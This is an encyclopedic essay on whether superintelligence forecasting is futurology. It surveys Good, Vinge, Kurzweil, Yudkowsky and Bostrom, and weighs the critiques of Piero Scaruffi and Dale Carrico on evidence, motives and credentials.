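# Is superintelligence forecasting futurology? Critics from philosophy and technology studies, and the question of credentials

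## The forecasts, the forecasters and the three charges against them

Superintelligence forecasting is the attempt to predict whether machines will far exceed human intelligence, roughly when, and what would follow. It goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and for forty years it appeared mostly in technical essays, science fiction and popular books. Since 2005 some forecasters have held university posts in philosophy, and their ideas have spread into artificial intelligence (AI) companies and politics. Advocates, some hopeful about such machines and some afraid of them, hold that people can forecast superintelligence well enough for the subject to deserve serious study. Critics reply that this is futurology, meaning claims about the distant future that look scientific but lack the checks of science.

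### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. A machine that outdid the best physicists, novelists and diplomats at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also ruled out companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects, even though they do things that no individual can. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example.

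An intelligence explosion is one account of how a superintelligence might arise. Machines improve machines in a feedback loop, with each generation more capable than the last and often quicker to arrive. Suppose engineers build a program slightly better than they are at designing AI. It produces a better designer in a year, that one produces the next in six months, and so on. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement needing to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to half of another, one initial step yields only two steps in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At nine-tenths, the total is ten. At one or above, the total has no mathematical limit, and growth continues until it meets a physical one.

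The growth premise is the assumption that improvements in machine intelligence make the next improvements come fast enough to sustain an explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three kinds of explosion by the improvements they need. The first needs only better software, the second also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI to speed up chip production as well.

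A singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) illustrated this limit on foresight with his own field, science fiction. Writers used to set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future, he wrote, but when they extrapolated carefully they now met "an opaque wall across the future", and it was not far off.

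Each of the three ideas can be separated from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman machines. Bostrom's 1998 paper describes a superintelligence without an explosion. If a program is as clever as a person and chipmakers keep doubling the speed of the hardware, then after a few doublings the same software thinks several times faster than anyone alive. Vinge doubted that speed alone would amount to much, and questioned whether a dog's mind run for a thousand years would produce any human insight. An explosion could also begin but stall well short of superintelligence if the gains shrink at each round.

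"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these words. Yudkowsky's essay separates three schools of thought behind it. The first holds that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones. The second, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict what happens once something smarter than people exists. The third holds that self-improvement becomes a runaway process. Moderate versions of these ideas support each other, but strong versions conflict, since a forecaster cannot both extend the curve to 2099 and say that the future after the first superhuman mind is unknowable. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", but he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is a claim about acceleration rather than Vinge's unpredictability. Bostrom (2014) avoided the word in *Superintelligence*,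 partly because of its "techno-utopian connotations".

### Five forecasters

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. When he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned this into a formal argument. Good thought it "more probable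 than not" that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist who had won several Hugo Awards for science fiction, according to the biographical note on a reprint of his essay *What is the Singularity?*. He wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. It predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. Vinge based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. If the prediction failed, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s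 because engineers could not automate the complexity of their design work, and no machine would ever "wake up".

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and popular author Ray Kurzweil expected human-level machines by the end of the 2020s. He set the Singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Kurzweil grants that nobody can predict a single project or company, but he compares technology to a gas, which the laws of thermodynamics describe very reliably as a whole even though no physicist can track one molecule. The 2045 date is less well supported. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*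 reconstructs it as an extrapolation from hardware plus a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer with no university post. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to set up in 2000, was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to speed up the singularity, but within months he started to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent. In the 2007 essay he forecasts a mechanism rather than a year. Once the feedback loop passes its threshold, he argues, progress will move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and minds far beyond the human will appear before physical limits stop it. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduces him as a "decision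 theorist", and the quotation marks are the article's own.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics, logic and computational neuroscience, was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024 and directed its Future of Humanity Institute. His 1998 paper set out a case for superintelligence by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript he explained that there could also be a case against it, and that he put the probability below one half. His 2014 book became a surprise best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). It argues that an intelligence explosion would carry such risks that it deserves the most serious study even if its probability is moderately small, which is a more careful claim than a predicted date. Bostrom also criticizes his fellow forecasters, saying that predictions of AI in twenty years are popular because twenty years is close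 enough to get attention, distant enough to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe, and about as long as the forecaster has left before retirement.

### Futurology, transhumanism and technology studies

Futurology began as a neutral word, even a hopeful one. Ossip Flechtheim, a Marxist scholar in exile in New York, coined it in the 1940s. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futurology* says he wanted a science of reliable prediction. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, says he wanted a more systematic kind of utopian reflection on the present. Andersson, a historian working from Flechtheim's own book, is probably the better guide. The ambition to predict was strongest at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, where Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon presented a general theory of prediction in 1964. They relied on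 the Delphi method, in which researchers asked experts how likely various developments were and when to expect them, showed them the majority view, invited them to revise their answers, and treated convergence as accuracy. One development they asked about was computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence.

"Futurology" was already a term of reproach in the 1960s. Flechtheim opened the German edition of his book with two dictionary entries. A West German encyclopedia of 1968 defined futurology as the "systematic and critical analysis of future issues", while an East German dictionary of 1967 defined it as the efforts of "bourgeois scientists and planners in imperialist states" to foresee the development of capitalism. In the West, the word fell out of favor because the promised science of prediction never came. Practitioners now say "futures studies", and The Encyclopedia of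 Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* explains the plural as an admission that many futures are possible. Critics who call superintelligence forecasts futurology are therefore grouping them with a project that failed. The label has some basis, since Bostrom's 1998 paper appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*.

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits, for example by extending life or expanding the mind. It shares both people and ideas with superintelligence forecasting. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Edge's *Nick Bostrom* puts its later membership at about 4,400. Dejan Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a survey hostile to most AI speculation, treats transhumanism as part of a "techno-utopian complex" whose other parts are total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum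 of everyone's well-being, and strong longtermism, which gives the far future the greatest moral weight. The overlap between transhumanism and superintelligence forecasting is only partial, because a person can expect superintelligent machines without wanting to live for centuries.

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how people make, believe, fund and use science and technology. STS scholars ask who made a forecast, who paid for it and who changed their plans because of it. Moore's law shows why these questions are worth asking. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and later predicted a doubling every two years. Chip manufacturers, as Bostrom noted in a 1998 paper, rely on the law when they decide what to develop next to stay competitive, and this has helped make the prediction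 come true.

### Three charges

Critics of superintelligence forecasting usually make several accusations at once. Grba's abstract, for example, lists religiosity, "intellectual charlatanism", dubious academic research and suspicious entrepreneurship in a single sentence. The critics are making at least three separate charges, which need different evidence.

One charge is that the evidence is too thin. Bostrom's 1998 paper is a useful example because it includes the calculations behind its forecast. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that pass signals a hundred times a second at some five bits each, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, had arrived at 10¹⁴. That thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so it shifts the date by only ten to fifteen years if computers double in speed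 every twelve to eighteen months. Bostrom therefore expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He had no such trend to work from for software. His estimate of how long it would take to learn enough about the brain to imitate its methods was "a wild guess" of "something like fifteen years". In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, on schedule, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough.

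Critics sometimes overstate this charge. Grba complains that Bostrom's 2014 book never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, but its second chapter covers possible paths towards human-level machine intelligence. A critic may find those paths unconvincing, but that is a different complaint and takes more work to defend.

Another charge is that the forecasts serve social purposes, whether or not they are true. They may promote the forecaster. In advance praise for Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Peter Diamandis calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". The two men had founded a private institute, Singularity University, in 2009. Forecasts may also console. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil promises that "our mortality will be in our own hands", which helps explain why mockers speak of "the rapture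 of the geeks". Consolation fits Vinge less well, since he thought human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest.

The remaining charge is that the forecasters' titles earn them trust they do not deserve. It raises the credentials question, which is whether a forecaster's degree, post or institution is a reason to believe the forecast. The title page of *Superintelligence* lists two directorships and a professorship at Oxford, above the imprint of the university's own press. Academic authors routinely list their posts, and there is nothing improper in that. The worry is that readers may move from "an Oxford professor says so" to "this is probably right" without asking what expertise the professorship is evidence of. The charge hardly applies to Yudkowsky, who has no post. It also fits Good awkwardly, because a statistician at a computing laboratory in 1965 was about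 as close to the subject as anyone could be.

Each of these charges can apply without the other two. Suppose a man writes in his diary that there will be a solar eclipse next August because he dreamt of one. His evidence is worthless, but he promotes nothing, comforts nobody and has no title. A cruise company takes the date of the same eclipse from an astronomical almanac and uses it to sell cruises. The company has a commercial motive, but its evidence is excellent and no customer books because of its academic standing. A professor of ethics who has read the almanac mentions the date at dinner, and her guests believe her because she is a professor. Her forecast is sound and she has nothing to sell, but her chair in ethics is no reason to trust her on eclipses.

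In much of the argument over superintelligence, each side answers a charge the other did not make. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 of people who hear about the singularity, dismiss it as "geek religion" and come away with none of the theses. He was right that the dismissal does not address the theses. When critics call Kurzweil's vision religious, he points to his data, and his 2005 book contains more than forty graphs of exponential trends. The graphs are relevant to whether the evidence is thin, but not to whether people buy the book because they are afraid to die.

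## Piero Scaruffi: faster hardware is not intelligence

Piero Scaruffi accepts that computers have improved very quickly, but he denies that graphs of their speed, like Kurzweil's, are evidence about intelligence. He calls himself "a historian, not a futurist" in this debate. He is an Italian-American writer, born in 1955, with a mathematics degree from the University of Turin. According to *Piero Scaruffi's academic Biography*, he moved to California in 1983 to work for Olivetti, the Italian computer maker, and founded its Artificial Intelligence Center in 1985. His résumé lists 62 engineers on the center's staff and projects that included neural networks and language processing. He later spent a year at Stanford as a visiting scholar, worked as a software architect and published long histories of rock and jazz. Unlike Bostrom, he had managed AI engineers for years, but he had left Olivetti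 by 1995, about a decade before the revival of neural networks that he writes about.

Scaruffi first made his case in an essay, *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded, published it on its website on 11 February 2013, and readers disputed it in the comments. Scaruffi turned the essay into a book the same year, revised the book in 2016 as *Intelligence is not Artificial*, and greatly expanded it in 2018.

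### Smaller machines, old ideas

Scaruffi claims that AI has had no conceptual breakthrough since the 1980s. Neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, go back to 1957. He says they worked in the 2000s mainly because computers had become faster and cheaper, and he writes that "equating miniaturization to intelligence is like equating an improved wallet to wealth". His example is an experiment by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, in which a network learned to recognize cats from a large collection of images. Nobody would have tried this on the computers of thirty years earlier, but in his view it involved no new paradigm. Likewise, he says engineers could have built all of today's robots in 1980 if they had had today's factories.

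He also notices that old predictions about computer hardware were usually too cautious, while those about software were usually too hopeful. For example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This is a good objection to forecasts that extend a hardware curve and assume the software will follow. Bostrom's 1998 paper has that weakness, since it estimates hardware carefully but makes a "wild guess" about software. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2016) asks for a different graph, titled "Exponential Growth in Computational Math", because an intelligent machine would need the right algorithms as well as a fast processor.

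His evidence that the ideas have stood still is weaker. He says it is hard to name a program that nobody could have written fifty years ago in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s. But with enough memory and time, Fortran can express any program that another language can. That would include a superintelligent program, so the test cannot detect progress of any kind.

The cat experiment also counts against Scaruffi's argument. If an idea fails on a slow computer and works on a fast one, then speed was part of what was missing, and hardware trends are some evidence about what machines will be able to do. Scaruffi does show that forecasters need to justify their claims about how much ability a given increase in computing power adds, but he does not show that it adds none.

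In the 2018 edition, Scaruffi argues that the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion is not new. James Watt's steam engines helped John Wilkinson make the metal for better steam engines, and machines have been helping people build better machines ever since. The steam loop accelerated for a while, and then the electric motor made the steam engine obsolete. The example shows that such a loop can run for a long time without exploding. But people designed each improvement to the steam engine, as Scaruffi admits, whereas Good asked what would happen once machines did the designing. Scaruffi thought that prospect was remote, partly because no software could yet write other software, which is no longer true.

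### Radio stations, cars and the S-curve

Scaruffi argues that Kurzweil's exponential curves are nothing special because almost every successful technology has had one. The United States had 5 radio stations in 1921 and 525 in 1923. It produced 11,200 cars in 1903 and 1.5 million in 1916. Five percent of its households had a telephone in 1900, and 40 percent had one by 1917. Car production doubled about every 22 months for thirteen years, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law. Had it continued at that rate for another thirteen years, American factories would have made 200 million cars in 1929, more than one for every person in the country.

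Growth of this sort tends to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth in each period is r × N × (1 − N/K), where N is the current number, K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. While N is tiny compared with K, 1 − N/K is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is 90 percent of the exponential rate at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 percent at half the ceiling. A forecaster with only early, somewhat noisy data cannot tell where the ceiling is. Scaruffi's examples matter because Kurzweil can fit an exponential curve to decades of data and still have little evidence about when the growth will stop.

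However, Scaruffi does not know where the ceiling is either. Car sales level off because people can only use so many cars. If the ceiling for machine ability is far above human ability, the curve will pass through superintelligence before it flattens. Kurzweil's argument also does not require endless growth. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explained that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is much less optimistic than Kurzweil, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really an S-curve or something similar. Aaronson doubts that the trends will continue until they reach fundamental physical limits, as Kurzweil expects.

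A reader, SHaGGGz, replied under Scaruffi's essay that a list of separate S-curves has little bearing on Kurzweil's thesis, because Kurzweil claims that information technology grows exponentially across successive technologies, with another taking over when one levels off. Scaruffi had tried to answer this objection in the essay. Kurzweil's graph of computing begins with the electromechanical tabulators of a century ago, which Scaruffi likened to comparing a windmill with a horse. The windmill is far more powerful, he argued, but windmills will not keep improving by the same margin. Another reader doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure windmills, mechanical devices and electronics on a single scale.

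SHaGGGz is right that a series of S-curves can keep climbing long after any one of them has flattened. Scaruffi's own example of the steam engine fits this pattern, since a better kind of motor replaced it. But the series may still end, because someone has to invent the next technology, and the earlier curves are only weak evidence that anyone will.

Among the failed extrapolations in his book, Scaruffi includes Heinz von Foerster's 1960 prediction that population growth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By the mid-2020s there were a little over eight billion people, and growth had been slowing for decades. Scaruffi files this under exponential trends, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity on any date. Von Foerster used a steeper curve, in which the growth rate itself rises as the population grows. That makes it a better warning than Scaruffi realized, because an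 intelligence explosion would also need growth that feeds on itself in this way. (Whether returns to AI research diminish too quickly for that is a separate matter, which he does not examine.)

### Football instead of conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Scaruffi objects that this test hides the body, and that people are animals before they are brains. He says that what we call intelligence is the whole repertory of human skills, "from eating to theorizing". He therefore proposes giving a football to a robot and a person to see which dribbles better. A computer that beats the world chess champion does not impress him much, but a robot that dribbled better than Lionel Messi would. He thought the year 3450 was a realistic date for an android that plays decent football. He also liked to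 ask when a machine would manage to cross a street with no traffic light.

Football is a reasonable reminder that chess was never a good measure of general ability, but it is a poor test of the forecasts. A physicist paralyzed from the neck down cannot play football, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for it. Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at designing machines, which is mostly desk work. Physical skill matters more to the "full-stack" explosion that Forethought describes, in which AI must also speed up chip production, because a robot that cannot cope with a busy street might not be much use in building a factory.

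The book makes a better argument about skills in the physical world. Scaruffi points out that people often rearrange the world so that a machine can operate in it, and then credit the machine. A robot could easily change three dollars at an airport counter, where there are forms and fixed procedures. It would struggle much more at the border between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, where a traveler has to pick an honest money changer out of a crowd, bargain over the rate and watch for pickpockets. Likewise, he says, a locomotive does not know the way, because the rails constrain it. Skeptics can usefully ask of any impressive demonstration how much it depends on the surroundings. But the answer applies to particular machines at a particular time, and it can change. SHaGGGz noted that driverless vehicles had already competed off-road when Scaruffi wrote that they needed well-marked lanes.

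SHaGGGz also accused Scaruffi of moving the bar, complaining that whenever machines master a skill, it stops counting as intelligence. Crossing a street combines many separate abilities, so machines could improve at all of them for years and still fail Scaruffi's test. The accusation is partly fair. Scaruffi does name his tests in advance, and they are hard. But in the book he imagines engineers designing a robot that intercepts every ball and shoots with perfect precision, and he says it would not count, because clocks and photocopiers also do things that people cannot. This makes it hard to say what a robot would have to do to pass.

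### What "superhuman" could mean

Scaruffi asks what a superhuman intelligence could do that he cannot, and says he has not seen a definite answer. If the answer is that people cannot conceive of it, he thinks they are back to believing in angels and miracles. He also suspects that "intelligence" is the wrong word for machines, as "leaves" would be for people. SHaGGGz replied that people routinely speak of more and less intelligent animals, so the word has never applied only to humans. Scaruffi himself applies it to both animals and machines when he calls machines less intelligent than a chimp.

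Scaruffi has two arguments that machines could not surpass people in any deep sense. One relies on theorems from the 1930s. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is logically valid. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. His proof supposes that a program H always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite of H's answer. When D is given its own text, it stops if H's answer is that it will not, and runs forever if H's answer is that it will. So H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist.

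Scaruffi writes that humans discovered and proved these theorems "but machines cannot". This confuses proving a theorem about a limit with escaping the limit. The proof above is a finite series of logical steps, so a computer can work through it. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore published a machine-checked proof of Turing's theorem in 1984, almost thirty years before the essay. There is also no sign that people can do what the theorem shows to be impossible for programs. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one will run forever only if the theorem is true, and mathematicians needed about 350 years to prove that.

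Scaruffi seems to have lost confidence in this argument. In the essay, he compares ignoring it to ignoring the evidence that the Earth goes around the Sun. In the 2016 book, he presents it as part of the history of the debate and adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has specified what such machines will never do better than people.

His other argument comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the human mind can understand anything in a universe that runs on universal laws. Scaruffi concludes that a machine too intelligent for people to understand would have to break the laws of nature, and so would not be a machine. But he also tends to agree with the philosopher Colin McGinn that every kind of brain has some things it can never grasp, which contradicts Deutsch's premise.

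If Deutsch is right, people can understand anything lawful given enough time, but how much time they need still matters. A laptop and a room-sized computer from 1950 can run the same programs in principle, but the laptop may finish in a second what would take the older machine years. A mind that worked like a good scientist's at a thousand times the speed would get through a thirty-year career in eleven days. People might eventually understand each of its discoveries and still be far too slow to check or direct its work. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires performance far beyond the human level, but not thoughts that humans could never follow. Vinge's doubt about speed, that a dog's mind would reach no human insight in a thousand years, does not apply here. The dog fails because its mind is limited, and Deutsch claims that ours is not limited in that way.

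Scaruffi's own examples raise the same difficulty about breadth. He writes that a person reads a few books a week, but a machine that understood language could read every digitized text in seconds and copy whatever another machine had learned. This is a fairly clear answer to his question about what a superhuman intelligence could do. Yet his "tentative conclusion" in the same book is that machines can be as intelligent as humans but not more intelligent. He concedes that this depends on a very vague definition of intelligence. In a closing note to the 2018 edition, he denies having argued that superhuman intelligence is impossible and says that it is already all around us. He means animals and clocks, which outdo people at particular things, so he has changed the meaning of "intelligence".

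### A religion without a timetable

Scaruffi writes that people have always expected some supernatural event, and that the singularity may become the new religion of the largely atheist technology world, complete with damnation and resurrection. In the book he describes it as religion in reverse, in which people build a god they will be unable to understand. He is more certain and more relaxed in the expanded edition, *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2019), where he calls the singularity "obviously a new form of religion" and sees nothing wrong with that, provided nobody takes it for science. Scholars such as Robert Geraci, whom he cites, have worked out the comparison in more detail.

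The comparison might explain why some people find the forecasts attractive, but it doesn't show whether machines will improve themselves. Scaruffi partly recognizes this, because he applies the same suspicion to his own side. He observes that people have already learned from astronomy and biology that they are not special, and that another kind of "religion" may make them reluctant to accept the same lesson from AI.

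Scaruffi's complaint about method is more useful. He calls the singularity argument "mostly a philosophical (not scientific) argument" and says that, as far as he knows, nobody who makes a living from it has published a roadmap of predictions. He wants forecasters to give dates for when machines will manage ordinary tasks, such as reading a handwritten number as accurately as a person does. The public could then check, years before the predicted singularity, whether the forecasts were proving accurate.

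The demand is sensible, but Scaruffi is wrong that nobody had met it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book that Scaruffi discusses and dislikes, Kurzweil set out what he expected for 2009, 2019 and 2029. SHaGGGz mentioned the report in which Kurzweil later reviewed his progress. The complaint fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky better, since they mostly forecast a mechanism and its dangers. Scaruffi deserves some credit for giving dates himself, although he estimated that machines able to read a novel were fifty to a hundred years away, and they arrived in about ten.

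### Afraid that AI will come too late

Scaruffi wants more AI, though he could easily be taken for an opponent of it. In an interview for a Chinese magazine, in *Humankind 2.0* (Scaruffi, 2016), he says he is scared that AI "will not arrive soon enough". Populations are aging, families are having fewer children, and most old people will not be able to afford a human nurse around the clock. He expects robots to do the shopping, check blood pressure and perhaps keep people company. He also hopes that everyone will become rich within about fifty years, and asks who will then collect the garbage.

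In a chapter calling the singularity a waste of time, Scaruffi argues that it distracts from dangers he considers better established, including climate change, pollution, nuclear war and epidemics (he singled out coronaviruses before 2020). Climate scientists have published detailed roadmaps of what will happen if current trends continue, he says, and the singularity's supporters have not. He also worries about funding. The American government abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics experiment, while AI laboratories kept their funding by making exciting promises. He thinks the collider would have been more useful than Apple's voice assistant Siri.

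This argument depends on the earlier ones. If superintelligence is centuries away, time spent on it takes time away from climate change. But if it has even a modest chance of arriving within a few decades, and could be as dangerous as Bostrom fears, it deserves attention alongside nuclear war. The attention is wasted only if the forecasts are false, so Scaruffi cannot use the waste as evidence that they are false.

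Kurzweil and Moravec were writing about superhuman machines when few Americans took AI seriously, and Scaruffi wonders whether they helped to bring about the later investment in neural networks. If they did, that conflicts with his complaint about funding, because the talk he considers a waste of time helped to fund the machines he fears will come too late.

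## Dale Carrico: futurology as promotion and faith

Scaruffi writes mainly about machines and turns to religion near the end. Dale Carrico, an American scholar of rhetoric, focuses more on the people who expect superintelligent machines. He asks why that future seems both desirable and plausible to them, and how their enthusiasm affects politics in the meantime. He calls their outlook "superlative futurology", meaning futurism that promises superintelligence, vastly extended powers or lifespans, and abundance for all.

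Carrico was a lecturer in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and taught critical theory at the San Francisco Art Institute. In *Thinking What We Are Doing*, Carrico (2017) says he usually titled the course he taught most often there "The Point Is To Change It", after Karl Marx. From 2004 to 2008 he was also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which later published Scaruffi's essay. During his fellowship, he told readers of the institute's website in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) that nobody needed to join a "marginal Robot Cult" to take part in the politics of technology.

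Carrico was an insider at the institute, though perhaps never a believer. Its fellows held a wide range of views, and some did not call themselves transhumanists, according to WordDisk's *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Carrico knew the people and the organizations, had sat on panels with them, and shared some of their politics, including support for a basic income. He also favors research into genetic medicine, so his opponents cannot easily dismiss him as afraid of new inventions.

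Carrico is so close to his subject that he may generalize from people he has quarreled with. A writer for The New Atlantis called one of his attacks "pretty much spot-on" but thought the cult comparison mostly wrong, and said that talking about "Robot Cultists" made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

### Technology and destiny

In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) draws seven distinctions that he thinks futurologists have to blur to make their forecasts sound convincing. He starts by denying that technology in general exists. There are only particular tools and techniques, and at any moment some are improving quickly, some have stalled, and some are becoming obsolete. Clothes and languages are techniques too, although people have stopped noticing. He argues that it therefore makes no sense to say that "technology" is accelerating, or to be for or against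 it, since someone might reasonably want both cheaper vaccines and fewer surveillance cameras.

Carrico worries that the general word "technology" leaves out the people involved. A forecaster who writes that technology will transform work does not mention employers, investors, regulators or unions, and readers may come to treat a series of human decisions as something outside human control, like the weather.

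That is a good warning about careless writing, but an average can be real even when its parts move in different directions. Some places still have cold years, yet Carrico himself writes in the same essay that the average global temperature is rising. A claim about an overall trend needs a defined measure that somebody has checked. Kurzweil's graphs of computing power per dollar meet that standard better than his broader claims about technological change. Good's intelligence explosion hardly depends on the point, because it needs only one technology to speed up, and Carrico accepts that particular research programs can do so for a while.

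Carrico similarly distinguishes progress from destiny. Progress is always towards some end, and people disagree about ends. "Enhancing" an athlete through drugs or surgery may make her faster but also damage her health, and few athletes reach the top or stay there. Whether this is an improvement depends on what she wants from her life. Carrico borrows the writer C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature is really a power some men possess, which they may or may not let others profit from.

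Forecasters turn progress into destiny when they stop arguing that an outcome is good and instead say it is inevitable. Carrico calls Moore's law their "curious destiny engine". He says that if the ideas behind AI are wrong, faster chips will no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses would. He also wrote in 2013 that AI's champions have "always only failed", a claim that is harder to defend now.

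He also lists supposedly inevitable things that never came, such as nuclear electricity too cheap to meter and the paperless office. Automation is the most instructive example. Factories did automate, but the promised leisure and prosperity for everyone did not follow, because unions were weak and taxes did little to spread the gains. So a forecaster can correctly predict a technology but be wrong about what it will do for people. That counts against Kurzweil's happier promises, though it gives no reason to doubt that the machines he predicts will be built.

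The charge that forecasters treat superintelligence as destiny fits some of them much better than others. Bostrom and Vinge did not present it as inevitable. Bostrom put its probability by 2033 below one half, and Vinge described what the world would look like if he turned out to be wrong.

### Trends and scenarios

Carrico's third distinction separates superlative futurology from the mainstream kind, which he finds in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. Mainstream futurologists mostly work with trends and scenarios, and he distrusts both.

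Carrico argues that a trend is a story somebody makes by picking past events that seem to belong together and narrating them as if from the future. When an influential fashion editor announces that wide trousers are the coming trend, she is partly telling shops what to stock. Carrico calls such announcements "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". Moore's law is a good example from computing, since chipmakers used the prediction as a target.

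Carrico does not object to prediction itself. He says every proper science has some foresight, because scientists build models of how things behave and form expectations from them. But he considers trends closer to narratives than to models.

But people can still test a story told backwards by comparing its predictions with later events. Bostrom's 1998 hardware forecast did well on such a test, and his guess about software did worse. Carrico is right that choosing the data gives forecasters a lot of freedom, but they lose that freedom once they publish a number and a date.

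Carrico considers scenarios a poor form of science fiction. They have a setting but lack a novel's plot, characters and themes, so readers fill the gap by imagining themselves in the setting. In his view, futurologists make up for these literary shortcomings by passing scenarios off as science. He thinks offering four alternative futures instead of one is hardly better, because established companies and officials have already decided which futures to include.

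Carrico's criticism is perceptive about why scenarios persuade people, but narrative richness is a strange standard for a forecast. A scenario can be useful with a thin plot, as a fire drill is. The richness Carrico misses would make a scenario better to read but a worse forecast, because each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a story needs three independent events, each with an 80 percent chance, the whole story has only about a 51 percent chance.

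### From God to superintelligence

According to Carrico, superlative futurologists inflate ordinary public problems until they resemble the traditional attributes of God. The problems make the futurologists' promises sound practical, and the religious overtones make the promises exciting.

| Ordinary problem | Superlative promise | Attribute of God | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security and usable software | Superintelligence | Omniscience, or knowing everything | Programmers put up with a word processor's bad corrections because they look forward to a machine with real judgment |
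| Medical research and access to health care | Supercapacitation, or vastly extended powers, often with near-immortality | Omnipotence, or being able to do anything | People hope to upload their minds into computers and escape illness and death |
| Welfare policy | Superabundance | Omnibenevolence, or perfect goodness | Nanotechnology makes goods so plentiful that nobody has to argue about sharing them |

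Carrico gives the word-processor example in *Superlative Church* (2007) and credits it to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In the 2007 version of the scheme, the middle promise was "superlongevity", a hugely extended life.

Carrico points out that theologians never reconciled God's attributes. A God who already knows everything that will happen seems unable to do otherwise, and a perfectly good God should not permit so much suffering. He thinks superlative futurologists have inherited this incoherence. But the difficulty comes from absolute attributes, such as knowing everything. A superintelligence only has to exceed people greatly in virtually every field, which is no more contradictory than a person greatly exceeding a chimpanzee. Carrico more or less concedes this when he says that no technology could literally deliver the divine attributes, and that futurologists scale them down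 to something that sounds possible. His argument is then about why the idea excites people.

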